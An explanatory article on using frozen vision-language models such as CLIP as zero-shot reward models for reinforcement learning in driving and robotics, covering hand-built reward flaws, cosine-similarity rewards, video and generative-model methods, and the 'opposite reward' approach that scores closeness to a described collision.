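# Frozen pretrained models as zero-shot reward models for driving agents, and how well their rewards generalise

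## What is a reward model, and what does zero-shot mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to make high rewards more likely. In a board game, the rules supply the reward. Driving has no built-in score, so people who train driving agents have mostly written reward formulas by hand. In the early 2020s, some researchers began to get rewards from large models trained on pictures and text instead. These models can compare a camera image with a sentence describing what the road should look like. A model whose output serves as the reward during training is called a reward model. The researchers hope that a model trained on so many kinds of scene will also give sensible rewards on roads and in traffic for which nobody has tuned a formula.

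### One car on one road

*VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) studies a single car driving in a simulator. At each time step, the car's controller, or policy, receives an observation: a top-down picture of the lanes and nearby vehicles, the current steering angle, throttle and speed, and the next 15 points of the planned route. The policy maps this observation to an action, which here is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The first number controls steering, and the second is throttle when positive and brake when negative. The simulator then advances one time step, the policy receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. The episode ends if the car hits something, strays more than 3 metres from the centre line, or stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds. The car then starts again somewhere else.

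The policy's target is the whole sum of rewards over a drive, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, both common choices in driving work, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The reward is the only part of the procedure that specifies what good driving is, so errors in it lead to driving errors.

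### Where the number usually comes from

The easiest reward to write is a sparse one, such as 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise, or −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is hard to get wrong, but it gives the policy little to learn from. An untrained policy almost never reaches the destination, so a success reward stays at zero for most of early training. If the only reward is a collision penalty, the policy can avoid it by not moving. Huang and colleagues trained a policy on a collision-only reward, and it averaged 0.01 km/h and covered 21 centimetres per episode. *DriveMind* (2025), which includes the same reward as a comparison, also explains that staying put is often the optimal strategy when there is no reward for going forward.

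Most groups therefore write a formula that gives some reward at every step. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that use CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator, and found that collision penalties, speed terms and penalties for drifting from the lane centre were among the most common components. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, used a hand-built reward that adds up five changes since the previous time step. The car gains one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and 0.05 for every km/h of added speed. It loses 0.00002 for every unit of new collision damage, 2 points for moving entirely onto the sidewalk and another 2 for moving entirely into the opposite lane. A partial overlap loses proportionally fewer points. Because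 only changes count, a car that leaves the sidewalk gets its points back. Formulas of this kind, whose weights people have to choose, are still in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses four terms, while *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) lists eleven, with weights from 3.0 for a collision to 0.000025 for each time step.

The alternative is a learned reward, a model fitted to data about driving. In inverse reinforcement learning, the data are demonstrations, and the algorithm searches for a reward under which the demonstrated driving scores well. In another method, people compare pairs of clips and the model learns to score the preferred clip higher. The designer no longer has to choose the reward's weights by hand, but learning the reward takes a lot of human driving or human judgement. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward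 Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) give the expense of human feedback as a main reason to look for other methods.

### Why driving rewards are hard to write

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them closely, and often wrote to the researchers for details missing from the papers. One difficulty they describe is that many things matter in a drive: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger stress and the effect on people outside the car. These come in different units, people would weigh them differently, and there is no accepted method for showing that one weighting is better than another.

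Some of Knox and colleagues' checks need no training. One is to compare the total reward for two trips. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the second, it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would choose the parked car. The researchers could estimate both totals for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total.

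CARLA's own formula is one of the seven. On a 1 km route, the crashing car gets 500 points for the 500 metres it covered and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, then loses 2 for leaving its lane, for a total of 501. The parked car gets 0 and a completed trip gets 1,003. The damage term barely changes the crashing car's total. Knox and colleagues put damage on a scale from 0 to 1, which may understate it, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues themselves suggest that a large collision penalty taught their agent to avoid pedestrians. But at a weight of 0.00002, damage would have to exceed 25 million units before parking scored higher than crashing, so the ordering probably holds.

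The two rewards that passed have a different problem, which shows up when the choice involves risk. Suppose a drive succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. There is some $p$ at which driving and staying parked have equal expected totals:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections gives about 0.8 for a success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Driving and waiting therefore score equally when $p$, the chance of crossing safely, is 0.83. Since the crossing is only about 20 metres long, a policy that crashes once every 110 metres does as well under this reward as one that refuses to drive. The most cautious of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues examined breaks even at about one crash per kilometre, which is still some 2,000 times the crash rate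 they estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. They had to assume path lengths and speeds for several papers, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but gaps of this size don't depend on such details.

Designers do have a reason to keep collision penalties low. Early in training, a policy crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty might teach it to stay parked, as happened with the collision-only reward. Knox and colleagues suggest using a low penalty as a temporary training aid and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. In practice, they found that all eight groups that described their design process had worked by trial and error, adjusting the terms or weights until the trained policy looked satisfactory. A formula tuned this way may fit the particular road, algorithm and training length its designer used, and nobody knows how it performs elsewhere.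 This is probably the best reason to suspect that hand-built rewards generalise badly, though it is an argument rather than measured evidence.

The survey stops around 2020, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still lists undesired risk tolerance and orderings that conflict with human judgement as difficulties of designing rewards by hand. In the simpler of the two rewards in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, reaching the goal has a weight of 2.0 and the collision penalty has a weight of 0.5. If each applies once per trip, a car that crashes on four trips and reaches its goal on a fifth gets the same total reward as a car that stays parked.

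Learning the reward from data doesn't remove the difficulty either. Many such methods learn only the weights on the reward's terms, so people still have to choose the terms. Neural networks can avoid hand-chosen terms, but Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to verify the learned reward without already knowing the right one. A reward from a pretrained model has the same problem.

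### Frozen models, embeddings and cosine similarity

Pretraining means training a neural network on a very large general dataset before using it for a particular task. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A frozen model's weights do not change after pretraining.

The frozen models in this field are mostly vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together, and the usual choice is a model from the CLIP family. A CLIP model has one encoder for images and one for sentences. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Pretraining uses pictures paired with captions, and moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Huang and colleagues' system uses a version trained on 2.32 billion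 such pairs.

To measure how well a picture $x$ and a sentence $y$ match, one takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. The cosine depends only on the arrows' directions, not their lengths. In its simplest form, the reward for a driving agent is the cosine between the current camera image and a language goal, a sentence describing what to seek or avoid.

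### What zero-shot rules out, and what it doesn't

Rocamonde and colleagues use "learning-free" as a synonym for zero-shot, which is the stricter and more useful reading. A zero-shot reward comes from a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed. The model gets a description of the task but no training data for it, such as labelled driving scenes, demonstrations or human preferences.

"Zero-shot" describes only the reward. The model was trained on billions of captioned pictures, so it has almost certainly seen roads. The policy can still be trained; Huang and colleagues' policy, for example, was trained for a million steps in the simulator.

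Using a model zero-shot still leaves the designer several choices. The designer picks the model, what the picture shows, and either one sentence or a pair, with one describing what is wanted and the other what is not. These choices can determine whether the method works at all. Rocamonde and colleagues tested CLIP on a standard toy problem in which a car must climb a hill. With the default line drawing, they could not train a successful policy from CLIP's scores. After they added realistic textures to the hill and the car, and a second sentence describing the neutral scene, most settings reached 100% success with the same model weights.

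"Zero-shot" is accurate about the data but indicates little about how much human judgement goes into the reward. Huang and colleagues limit their CLIP score to between −0.03 and 0.0, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1. They set these limits empirically. The rescaled score determines a target speed, and the reward for matching that speed is multiplied by hand-written terms for lane position, heading and steadiness. They describe the system as eliminating the need for explicit reward engineering, which seems generous. Knox and colleagues use a reward for keeping to the lane centre as an example of a formula that specifies how to drive when it should measure how the drive turned out. A designer who rewrites the sentence given to the model or moves the limits until the policy drives well is still designing the reward by trial and error, though with fewer settings to adjust.

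### When the reward model runs

In most of these systems, the reward model is used only during training. Huang and colleagues store the car's experiences in a buffer, periodically run CLIP on batches of the stored camera images, and add the resulting rewards to the buffer for the learning algorithm. They compute the sentence embeddings only once because these never change. After training, the policy drives without CLIP, which is useful because a large model may be too slow to run for every driving decision. Some other designs do query a large model while driving.

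It also means that two things can fail in a new place. The reward model may score an unfamiliar scene incorrectly, or the policy may drive badly there even though the reward model would have scored the scene correctly, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the other. In Huang and colleagues' system, the reward model, CLIP, receives camera images, while the policy receives the top-down map and route points.

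### Two simulators and four measures

Much of the early work uses Highway-env, a simple 2D simulator that shows traffic from above. The default task on the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page puts the car on a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles for 40 seconds, rewards speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, and gives −1 for a collision. The policy normally picks from a few commands, such as changing lane or speeding up, and built-in controllers do the steering, which makes learning much easier. But the images are coloured rectangles on a plain road, and the experiment with the textured hill suggests that such drawings are a poor match for a model trained on photographs.

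CARLA renders streets, weather, pedestrians and traffic in three dimensions, and the policy usually controls steering, throttle and brake directly. The simulator began with two towns, Town 1 for training, with 2.9 km of road, and Town 2 for testing, with 1.4 km. It now has ten official towns, some with roundabouts and multi-lane highways, but Delavari and colleagues found that most studies use only the first two. A held-out town is one in which the policy never trained. The choice of held-out towns varies between studies. For example, Huang and colleagues train in Town 2 and test in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5.

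The measures also vary. Success rate is the share of test episodes or routes that the car completes. In the original CARLA tests, a car succeeded if it reached the goal within the time limit. Collisions were logged but did not end the episode, so a car could hit something and still count as a success. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, a collision ends the episode. Route completion is normally the percentage of the planned route that the car covers. In Huang and colleagues' training results, however, it means the number of routes finished in one episode, so a "route completion" of 4.4 can appear in a table.

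Huang and colleagues define collision rate as the share of episodes with a collision, while other papers count collisions per episode or per kilometre. Collision speed is how fast the car was going when it hit something, which is a rough guide to severity. Neither means much without a measure of progress, because a car can avoid collisions by barely moving. In Huang and colleagues' training results, the method with the lowest collision rate, 0.013, moved the car only 21 centimetres.

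## How does a frozen model turn a picture and a sentence into a reward?

The most direct method uses how well a rendered picture matches a sentence as the reward, and leaves the rest of the training loop unchanged. Rocamonde and colleagues call this VLM-RM. They tested it mainly on a simulated humanoid robot, a convenient example because anyone can see whether the robot is doing what the sentence describes.

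### From a simulator state to a stored reward

Suppose the robot should kneel, and the language goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling". Training then goes like this:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into an embedding, just once.
2. The policy picks an action, and the simulator moves to a new state.
3. The simulator renders the new state as a picture.
4. The program puts the step into a buffer of experience that has no rewards yet.
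5. When the buffer is full (3,200 steps in the humanoid experiments), CLIP's image encoder turns all the pictures into embeddings in one batch.
6. The program takes the cosine between each picture's embedding and the sentence's embedding, and stores it as the reward for that step.
7. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the stored steps, and the cycle repeats.

As a formula, the reward for state $s$ is

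$$R(s) = \cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x_s),\, E_{\text{text}}(l)\big)$$

where $x_s$ is the picture of the state, $l$ is the sentence, and $E_{\text{image}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$ are CLIP's two encoders.

The reward depends on a single still picture. One picture is enough to judge whether an agent is kneeling, but a picture of a road shows where a car is and very little about how fast it is going.

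### Why matching pictures and sentences lie close together

CLIP was trained to work out which text belongs to which picture, not to score robots. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, used 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet.

*Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) describes one training step. The program takes a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions and computes the cosine for every possible pairing. With four pictures there are 16 cosines, of which 4 belong to true pairs and 12 to wrong ones. Training raises the $N$ true cosines and lowers the other $N^2 - N$. For picture $x_i$ with caption $y_i$, the quantity to minimise is

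$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(x_i, y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(x_i, y_j)/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences between cosines count. The full loss also includes the mirror image of this term, in which each caption has to find its picture.

To do well on millions of training batches, CLIP's encoders have to place a photo of someone kneeling nearer to captions about kneeling than to captions about standing or cars. To use CLIP as a reward model, the user replaces the caption with a goal. Even if CLIP never saw that exact sentence in training, the sentence's embedding should still be close to those of pictures that fit it.

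The loss only compares cosines with each other. Adding 0.1 to every cosine in the batch would leave the loss unchanged, so a cosine of 0.25 has no fixed meaning such as "a quarter done". This matters when an episode can end early. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Rocamonde and colleagues removed that rule because any positive reward, even a meaningless one, would teach the policy to keep the pole up. Similarly, if a driving simulator ends the episode at a collision and the cosines are all positive, the policy gets more reward by not crashing, whatever the pictures show.

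Captions also limit what the encoders learn. A caption for a street photo rarely gives the distance to the car in front, so training probably does little to make CLIP represent that distance precisely.

### A worked example, and a second sentence

Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the goal sentence has the embedding (0, 5), a frame of the robot crouching has (8, 6), and a frame of it kneeling has (3, 4). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives 30 for crouching and 20 for kneeling, which wrongly ranks crouching higher. Dividing each score by the lengths of the two embeddings corrects the order, giving 30/(5 × 10) = 0.6 for crouching and 20/(5 × 5) = 0.8 for kneeling. The policy therefore earns 0.2 more per step for kneeling than for crouching.

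A real picture also shows a floor, a background and some lighting, and these affect the cosine too. Rocamonde and colleagues' remedy is goal-baseline regularisation, which adds a second sentence describing the scene in its default state, here "a humanoid robot". This baseline is neutral, unlike the negative goals in some driving papers, which describe a danger. The method draws a line through the baseline embedding and the goal embedding and moves the picture's embedding part of the way towards that line:

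$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\, \text{proj}_L(\mathbf{s}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the embeddings of the picture, the goal and the baseline, all scaled to length 1, and $\text{proj}_L(\mathbf{s})$ is the point on the line nearest to $\mathbf{s}$:

$$\text{proj}_L(\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{b} + \frac{(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b})}{\lVert \mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b} \rVert^2}\,(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b})$$

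With $\alpha = 0$, the projection drops out and the formula reduces to the plain cosine, since $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g} \rVert^2 = \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ for vectors of length 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the reward depends only on the picture's position along the line from baseline to goal.

In this example, the baseline is at (1, 0, 0), the goal is at (0, 1, 0), and the third dimension represents the floor's appearance. The third frame below shows the same kneeling pose on an unusual floor.

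| Frame | Embedding at length 1 | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching, plain floor | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Kneeling, plain floor | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Kneeling, unusual floor | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Under the plain cosine, the unusual floor cuts kneeling's lead over crouching from 0.20 to 0.04. Full projection brings the lead back to 0.18. But full projection would have discarded something important if the third dimension had recorded whether the robot was toppling over. Because there is no way to be sure that the line captures everything relevant, Rocamonde and colleagues leave $\alpha$ as a setting to tune.

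Their evidence for the technique is mixed. It improved the scores on the textured version of the hill-climbing car and brought CLIP's scores for kneeling closer to human labels, especially with smaller models. But all the humanoid successes below used $\alpha = 0$. On the tasks that had failed, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made little difference and higher values made the results worse.

### What the humanoid learned

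Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses, describing each with the first sentence they thought of. The robot learned five of them with 100% success: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of trials and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect the robot's round feet may make the one-legged pose impossible. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may not pick up the difference.

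An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the 100 time steps. One of the researchers judged 100 episodes per task, all from the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. The researchers acknowledge that this protocol is basic and might be biased. They also tuned the learning algorithm's settings on kneeling, so the other four successes are better evidence that the method works with new sentences.

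They also used the kneeling task to test the effect of graphics. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate was 36%. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and fixing the camera at a better angle raised it to 100%. The sentence, the model and the robot's body were the same each time. Results from the hill-climbing car suggest why graphics matter. In the default line drawing, which no policy could learn from, CLIP's score peaked at roughly the right place, near the top of the hill. But the score did not rise steadily on the way there, so it gave the policy poor guidance.

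Model size made an even sharper difference. Of four CLIP models, only the largest, ViT-bigG-14, produced a kneeling robot. It succeeded in 100% of trials and the other three in none, with two training runs for each. The researchers also measured the rewards themselves, without training a policy. They labelled pictures as kneeling or not kneeling and computed the EPIC distance between reward and label, which for a task like this depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the two:

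$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a reward that is exactly backwards. It fell smoothly from the smallest model to the largest, while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. A modest gain in how well the reward judges pictures can therefore turn a failing policy into a successful one, or have no effect on it. These results date from 2023, so the models are now old.

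### Turning the score into a yes or no

Since a raw cosine has no fixed meaning, one option is to compare it with the cosines for other sentences. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, did this with a method that later papers call VLM-SR. They take the goal and a set of other goals from the same environment, and compute the probability that the picture $o$ shows the goal $l$ rather than one of the others:

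$$p = \frac{\exp(\cos(o, l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\cos(o, l')/\tau)}$$

The reward is 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$ and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 ends the episode. The softmax that produces $p$ compares the image with the goal and its alternatives, as CLIP compared images with captions in training. A low temperature magnifies small gaps between the cosines. If the goal has a cosine of 0.30 and two alternatives have 0.25 and 0.22, then $p$ is 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01 but only 0.49 at a temperature of 0.1. The designer must therefore choose a temperature, a threshold and a list of alternatives.

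Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on an emulated phone. The agents never received the true reward, which the researchers recorded only to check progress. The true reward rose as the CLIP reward rose, although a gap remained between them. The researchers saw no case within their training budget in which the true reward fell while the CLIP reward kept rising.

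Larger models helped here too. Increasing model size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved both precision and recall on recorded episodes from the house. Precision is the share of detected successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the model detects. Agents trained with the larger models also earned more true reward. The improvement was gradual, unlike in the kneeling result.

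Wording also mattered in the phone tasks, where "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]". Baumli and colleagues think this is because captions usually describe pictures and rarely give instructions. This suggests that a prompt for a driving reward should describe a road scene rather than give a command such as "drive safely".

### Comparing a whole video with the goal

Some goals are hard to recognise in one frame, so *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores a video of the whole episode. It uses S3D, a video model trained on narrated clips of people doing everyday things. It reduces each episode from 128 frames to 32 and encodes them as one embedding. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when it is the dot product of the video's embedding and the goal's embedding. RoboCLIP doesn't divide by the embeddings' lengths, so this is not strictly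 a cosine similarity.

The goal can be a sentence or another video. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, RoboCLIP with sentences such as "robot closing green drawer" achieved more than twice the task reward of two methods that learn from a demonstration. In a simulated kitchen that looked less like S3D's training videos, the researchers used a video of the task instead. The policy also copied the style of the demonstration, including an unnecessary twirl of the wrist. A demonstration is task-specific data, though, so only the sentence version is zero-shot. Both versions also relied on the true reward to pick the best checkpoint, which is impossible when no true reward is available.

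Sontakke and colleagues also tried ordinary CLIP on the last frame of each episode and got no useful signal. They suggest that a still image lacks information about motion and about whether the task is complete. This is consistent with the humanoid results, because kneeling is a pose that a still image can show, unlike the process of closing a drawer. In driving, a single frame can show that a car is in the right lane but not that it cut someone off.

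### Asking a model that writes text

CLIP only produces embeddings, but generative VLMs such as Gemini and GPT answer prompts about pictures in text, so one can ask them how well the robot is doing. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this as a comparison, asking for a score between 0 and 1 for each picture. In a drawer-opening task, the reward model they fitted to those scores gave zero throughout, probably because most of the scores were zero.

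Their own method asks an easier question. It shows the VLM two pictures from the robot's experience, has it describe and compare them, and then asks which is closer to the goal. If the VLM finds no difference, the program drops the pair. A small neural network $r$ then learns to reproduce the choices:

$$P(\text{picture 1 preferred to picture 0}) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_0) + \exp(r_1)}$$

So a picture whose reward is 1 higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The policy trains on $r$ while the VLM keeps labelling new pairs. The VLM's weights stay fixed and no person labels anything, but the reward is learned from pictures of the task.

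RL-VLM-F beat direct scoring on all seven tasks, which ranged from CartPole to folding cloth. Rewards from CLIP's cosine similarity solved only CartPole. On six tasks, the VLM's preferences worked at least as well as preferences computed from the benchmark's own hand-built reward, and on one of these, pushing a cube into a hole, they worked better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hand-built reward was at fault, since it also gave the robot credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. To help the VLM, they made the robot arm transparent in three tasks so that the object stood out, and for the cloth they had to switch from Gemini to GPT-4V.

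Generative Value Learning (GVL) also relies on comparison, but within a single video. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that when they gave a VLM the frames in order, its progress estimates tended to rise steadily however the attempt had gone. GVL therefore takes 30 frames, identifies the first one for the VLM, shuffles the rest, and prompts it for a completion percentage for each. The change in percentage between consecutive frames of the original video can then serve as a reward.

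GVL's predictions are scored by value-order correlation, the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the percentages put the frames in the right order and −1 if they reverse it. On one large set of demonstrations, GVL averaged 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the VLM was given one frame at a time. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, the median was 0.12, and it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example.

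Ma and colleagues also used the version with one example to decide how much each recorded step should count when a robot learns by imitation. Compared with imitation without this reward, the success rate rose on four of seven real tasks, stayed the same on one, and fell on two. The two that got worse had the lowest value-order correlations, 0.09 and 0.19, and their overhead camera did not show progress clearly.

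### Frozen models on robots in 2026

For open models, the weak point may have been the step of writing down a number. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, avoid it. They show a model the video up to time $t$ with a statement that the robot has completed the task, and read off the probability that the model's next word is "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{ instruction})$$

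A probability of 1% gives a reward of −4.6, and a probability of 50% gives −0.7. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, this method had an average value-order correlation of 0.87 on 33 robot datasets, compared with 0.22 for GVL and 0.84 for Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 0.43 and GVL scored 0.57. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat format imposed by Gemini's interface lowered their method's score.

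These value-order correlation scores, however, come from demonstrations, in which later frames really are better, so a model that raised its reward with every passing second would score perfectly. Chen and colleagues are aware of this and found in a separate test that the reward does change with the instruction. But a reward model also has to recognise failure, because a policy in training mostly fails.

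In *D&A*, published in November, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at unfolding it. The model wrote a program that rewarded differences between successive frames, so any movement counted as progress. They also measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well each method's final scores matched the true ranking of the attempts in their benchmark of 27 successes and 27 failures. GVL scored 0.27 and TOPReward 0.24, compared with 0.56 for Robometer. They argue that the two lower scores are partly due to ranking frames against each other within one video, because even a failed attempt has a best frame.

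Their method calls the VLM twice. The first call describes what happens in eight frames of the video, without access to the instruction. The second receives the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each frame against that. Withholding the instruction from the description step can hurt performance. On another benchmark, adding the success criterion to a direct prompt raised the score from 0.49 to 0.56, but describing the video without the instruction then lowered it to 0.46 because the descriptions left out relevant objects. Giving the describer a list of everything in the scene, relevant or not, raised the score to 0.63.

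With Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, D&A scored 0.67 on the first benchmark, above the trained reward models. With GPT-6 Astra, it scored highest on all three of the paper's benchmarks. The paper also tests D&A on a real robot arm that was supposed to put fruit in a bowl but kept picking up a toy ice cream cone. About 90 minutes of reinforcement learning on D&A's rewards raised the arm's success rate from 10% to 100%, while with TOPReward's rewards it ended at 5%. The test covered only one task, and the arm's starting policy could already grasp objects.

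Frozen models had looked weaker at the start of the year. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) gave 22 VLMs videos of robot attempts and asked for a progress score from 1 to 5. Their own model, trained on 45,000 scored episodes, did best, with an average error of 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini came close at 0.69, and the larger GPT-5 had 0.81. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of robot videos and 1.37 on another, so a low average is weak evidence that a model will score accurately on a robot or camera that the test didn't include.

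These errors carried over to the policies. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. On a real arm, they compared three sources of reward for two tasks:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
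| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, has an average error of 0.91 on the benchmark. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, but the difference on the monkey task is too large to be luck.

The type of error matters as well as the amount, because a missed success slows the policy's learning, while a false success teaches it to repeat a failure. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), which used a frozen Qwen3-VL as the reward for robot policies, gives this as the reason to want high precision. Its policy improved least on the one group of tasks, out of four, where the reward model did poorly. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reduces false successes by adjusting the wording of the instruction until it fits three to ten demonstrations. The model stays frozen, but the reward is no longer zero-shot.

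*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 VLMs on estimating progress from a single observation and found them still very sensitive to camera viewpoint, much as CLIP was with the kneeling robot.

*Reward-Zero* (2026) reports that comparing CLIP embeddings takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, while methods that have a VLM write a caption take about 2 seconds. Scoring a million training steps one after another would therefore take about 83 minutes with CLIP and 23 days with captions. The paper's CLIP reward was also slightly better at ranking the stages of a task, with 72% accuracy against 67% for the best captioning method. This may be why CLIP remains common in work that needs a reward at every step, even though much stronger models exist. D&A saves time by scoring eight frames per video and interpolating the rest, which suits a short grasping task better than a drive in which a pedestrian can appear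 between two scored frames.

Memmel and colleagues list delay and cost among D&A's limitations. They also list that the reward can only be as fine-grained as the description, which a faster model would not fix. Exact distances and positions are hard to put into words, and driving depends on them, including the gap to the next car and the offset from the lane centre.

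## Is it better to name the danger than the goal?

A picture can show whether someone is kneeling, but no single picture captures good driving. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes "drive safely" a poor language goal. A car can drive safely in an empty lane, in a queue or while overtaking, and these scenes have little in common that an encoder could pick up. A collision is much easier to imagine, so their method, LORD (Large models based Opposite Reward Design), compares the scene with the negative goal "a collision is happening" and gives the car more reward the less the two match.

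CLIP's training on captioned images gives the argument some support. People who post a photo of a crash will probably mention it in the caption, but few would caption ordinary traffic "driving safely". The negative sentence should therefore have a better-defined place among the image embeddings. But this is only a reason to expect the method to work, and Ye and colleagues tested it in Highway-env, where the images look very little like crash photos.

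### One minus the similarity

The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(o_t),\, E(l^-)\big)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation, $l^-$ is the negative goal and $E$ stands for the encoders that turn each into an embedding. Suppose a frame of open road has a cosine of 0.20 with the goal and a frame just before a crash has 0.30. The rewards are then 0.80 and 0.70. An ordinary collision penalty arrives only once the car has hit something, but this reward can fall while there is still time to brake or change lanes.

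Because the reward is nearly always positive and a crash ends the episode, the policy also has a large incentive to survive, as in CartPole. In a 60-step training episode, the length Ye and colleagues use, a car that crashes at step 20 loses 40 steps at about 0.80 each, or 32 points, ignoring discounting. Driving dangerously rather than on open road for the first 20 steps loses it only 20 × 0.10, or 2 points. With numbers like these, most of the incentive to avoid crashes comes from the 1 in the formula, which doesn't depend on the pretrained model. Ye and colleagues also train a policy on a constant reward, which shows how much the survival incentive achieves on its own.

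### Three ways to show the traffic

Ye and colleagues built three versions of the reward, each with its own kind of observation and its own frozen model.

The image version uses CLIP. Highway-env normally draws the agent's car as a green rectangle and the others as blue ones, and turns crashed cars red. Ye and colleagues suspected that these drawings were too unlike CLIP's training pictures, so they pasted in realistic images of cars, white for the agent's car and blue for the rest, and removed the background. They also changed the sentence to "White car collides with a blue car." They cropped the picture to a 224 × 224-pixel square around the white car. At the simulator's scale of 10 pixels per metre, the square reaches only about 11 metres ahead of the car's centre. CLIP's reward can therefore reflect a car that is nearly touching, but not a slow car 40 metres ahead.

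To capture speed, the video version stacks the latest 30 frames and uses S3D, the video model from RoboCLIP, to compare them with the same sentence. The frames cover two seconds, which is long enough to show a gap closing. But top-down traffic looks very different from the everyday tasks in S3D's training clips.

For the text version, a program writes a description of the traffic, and SentenceBERT, a language model that turns sentences into embeddings, compares it with "a collision is happening". To write the description, the program first works out the time to collision with each nearby car. For a car ahead in the same lane, this is the gap divided by the closing speed:

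$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{front}}}$$

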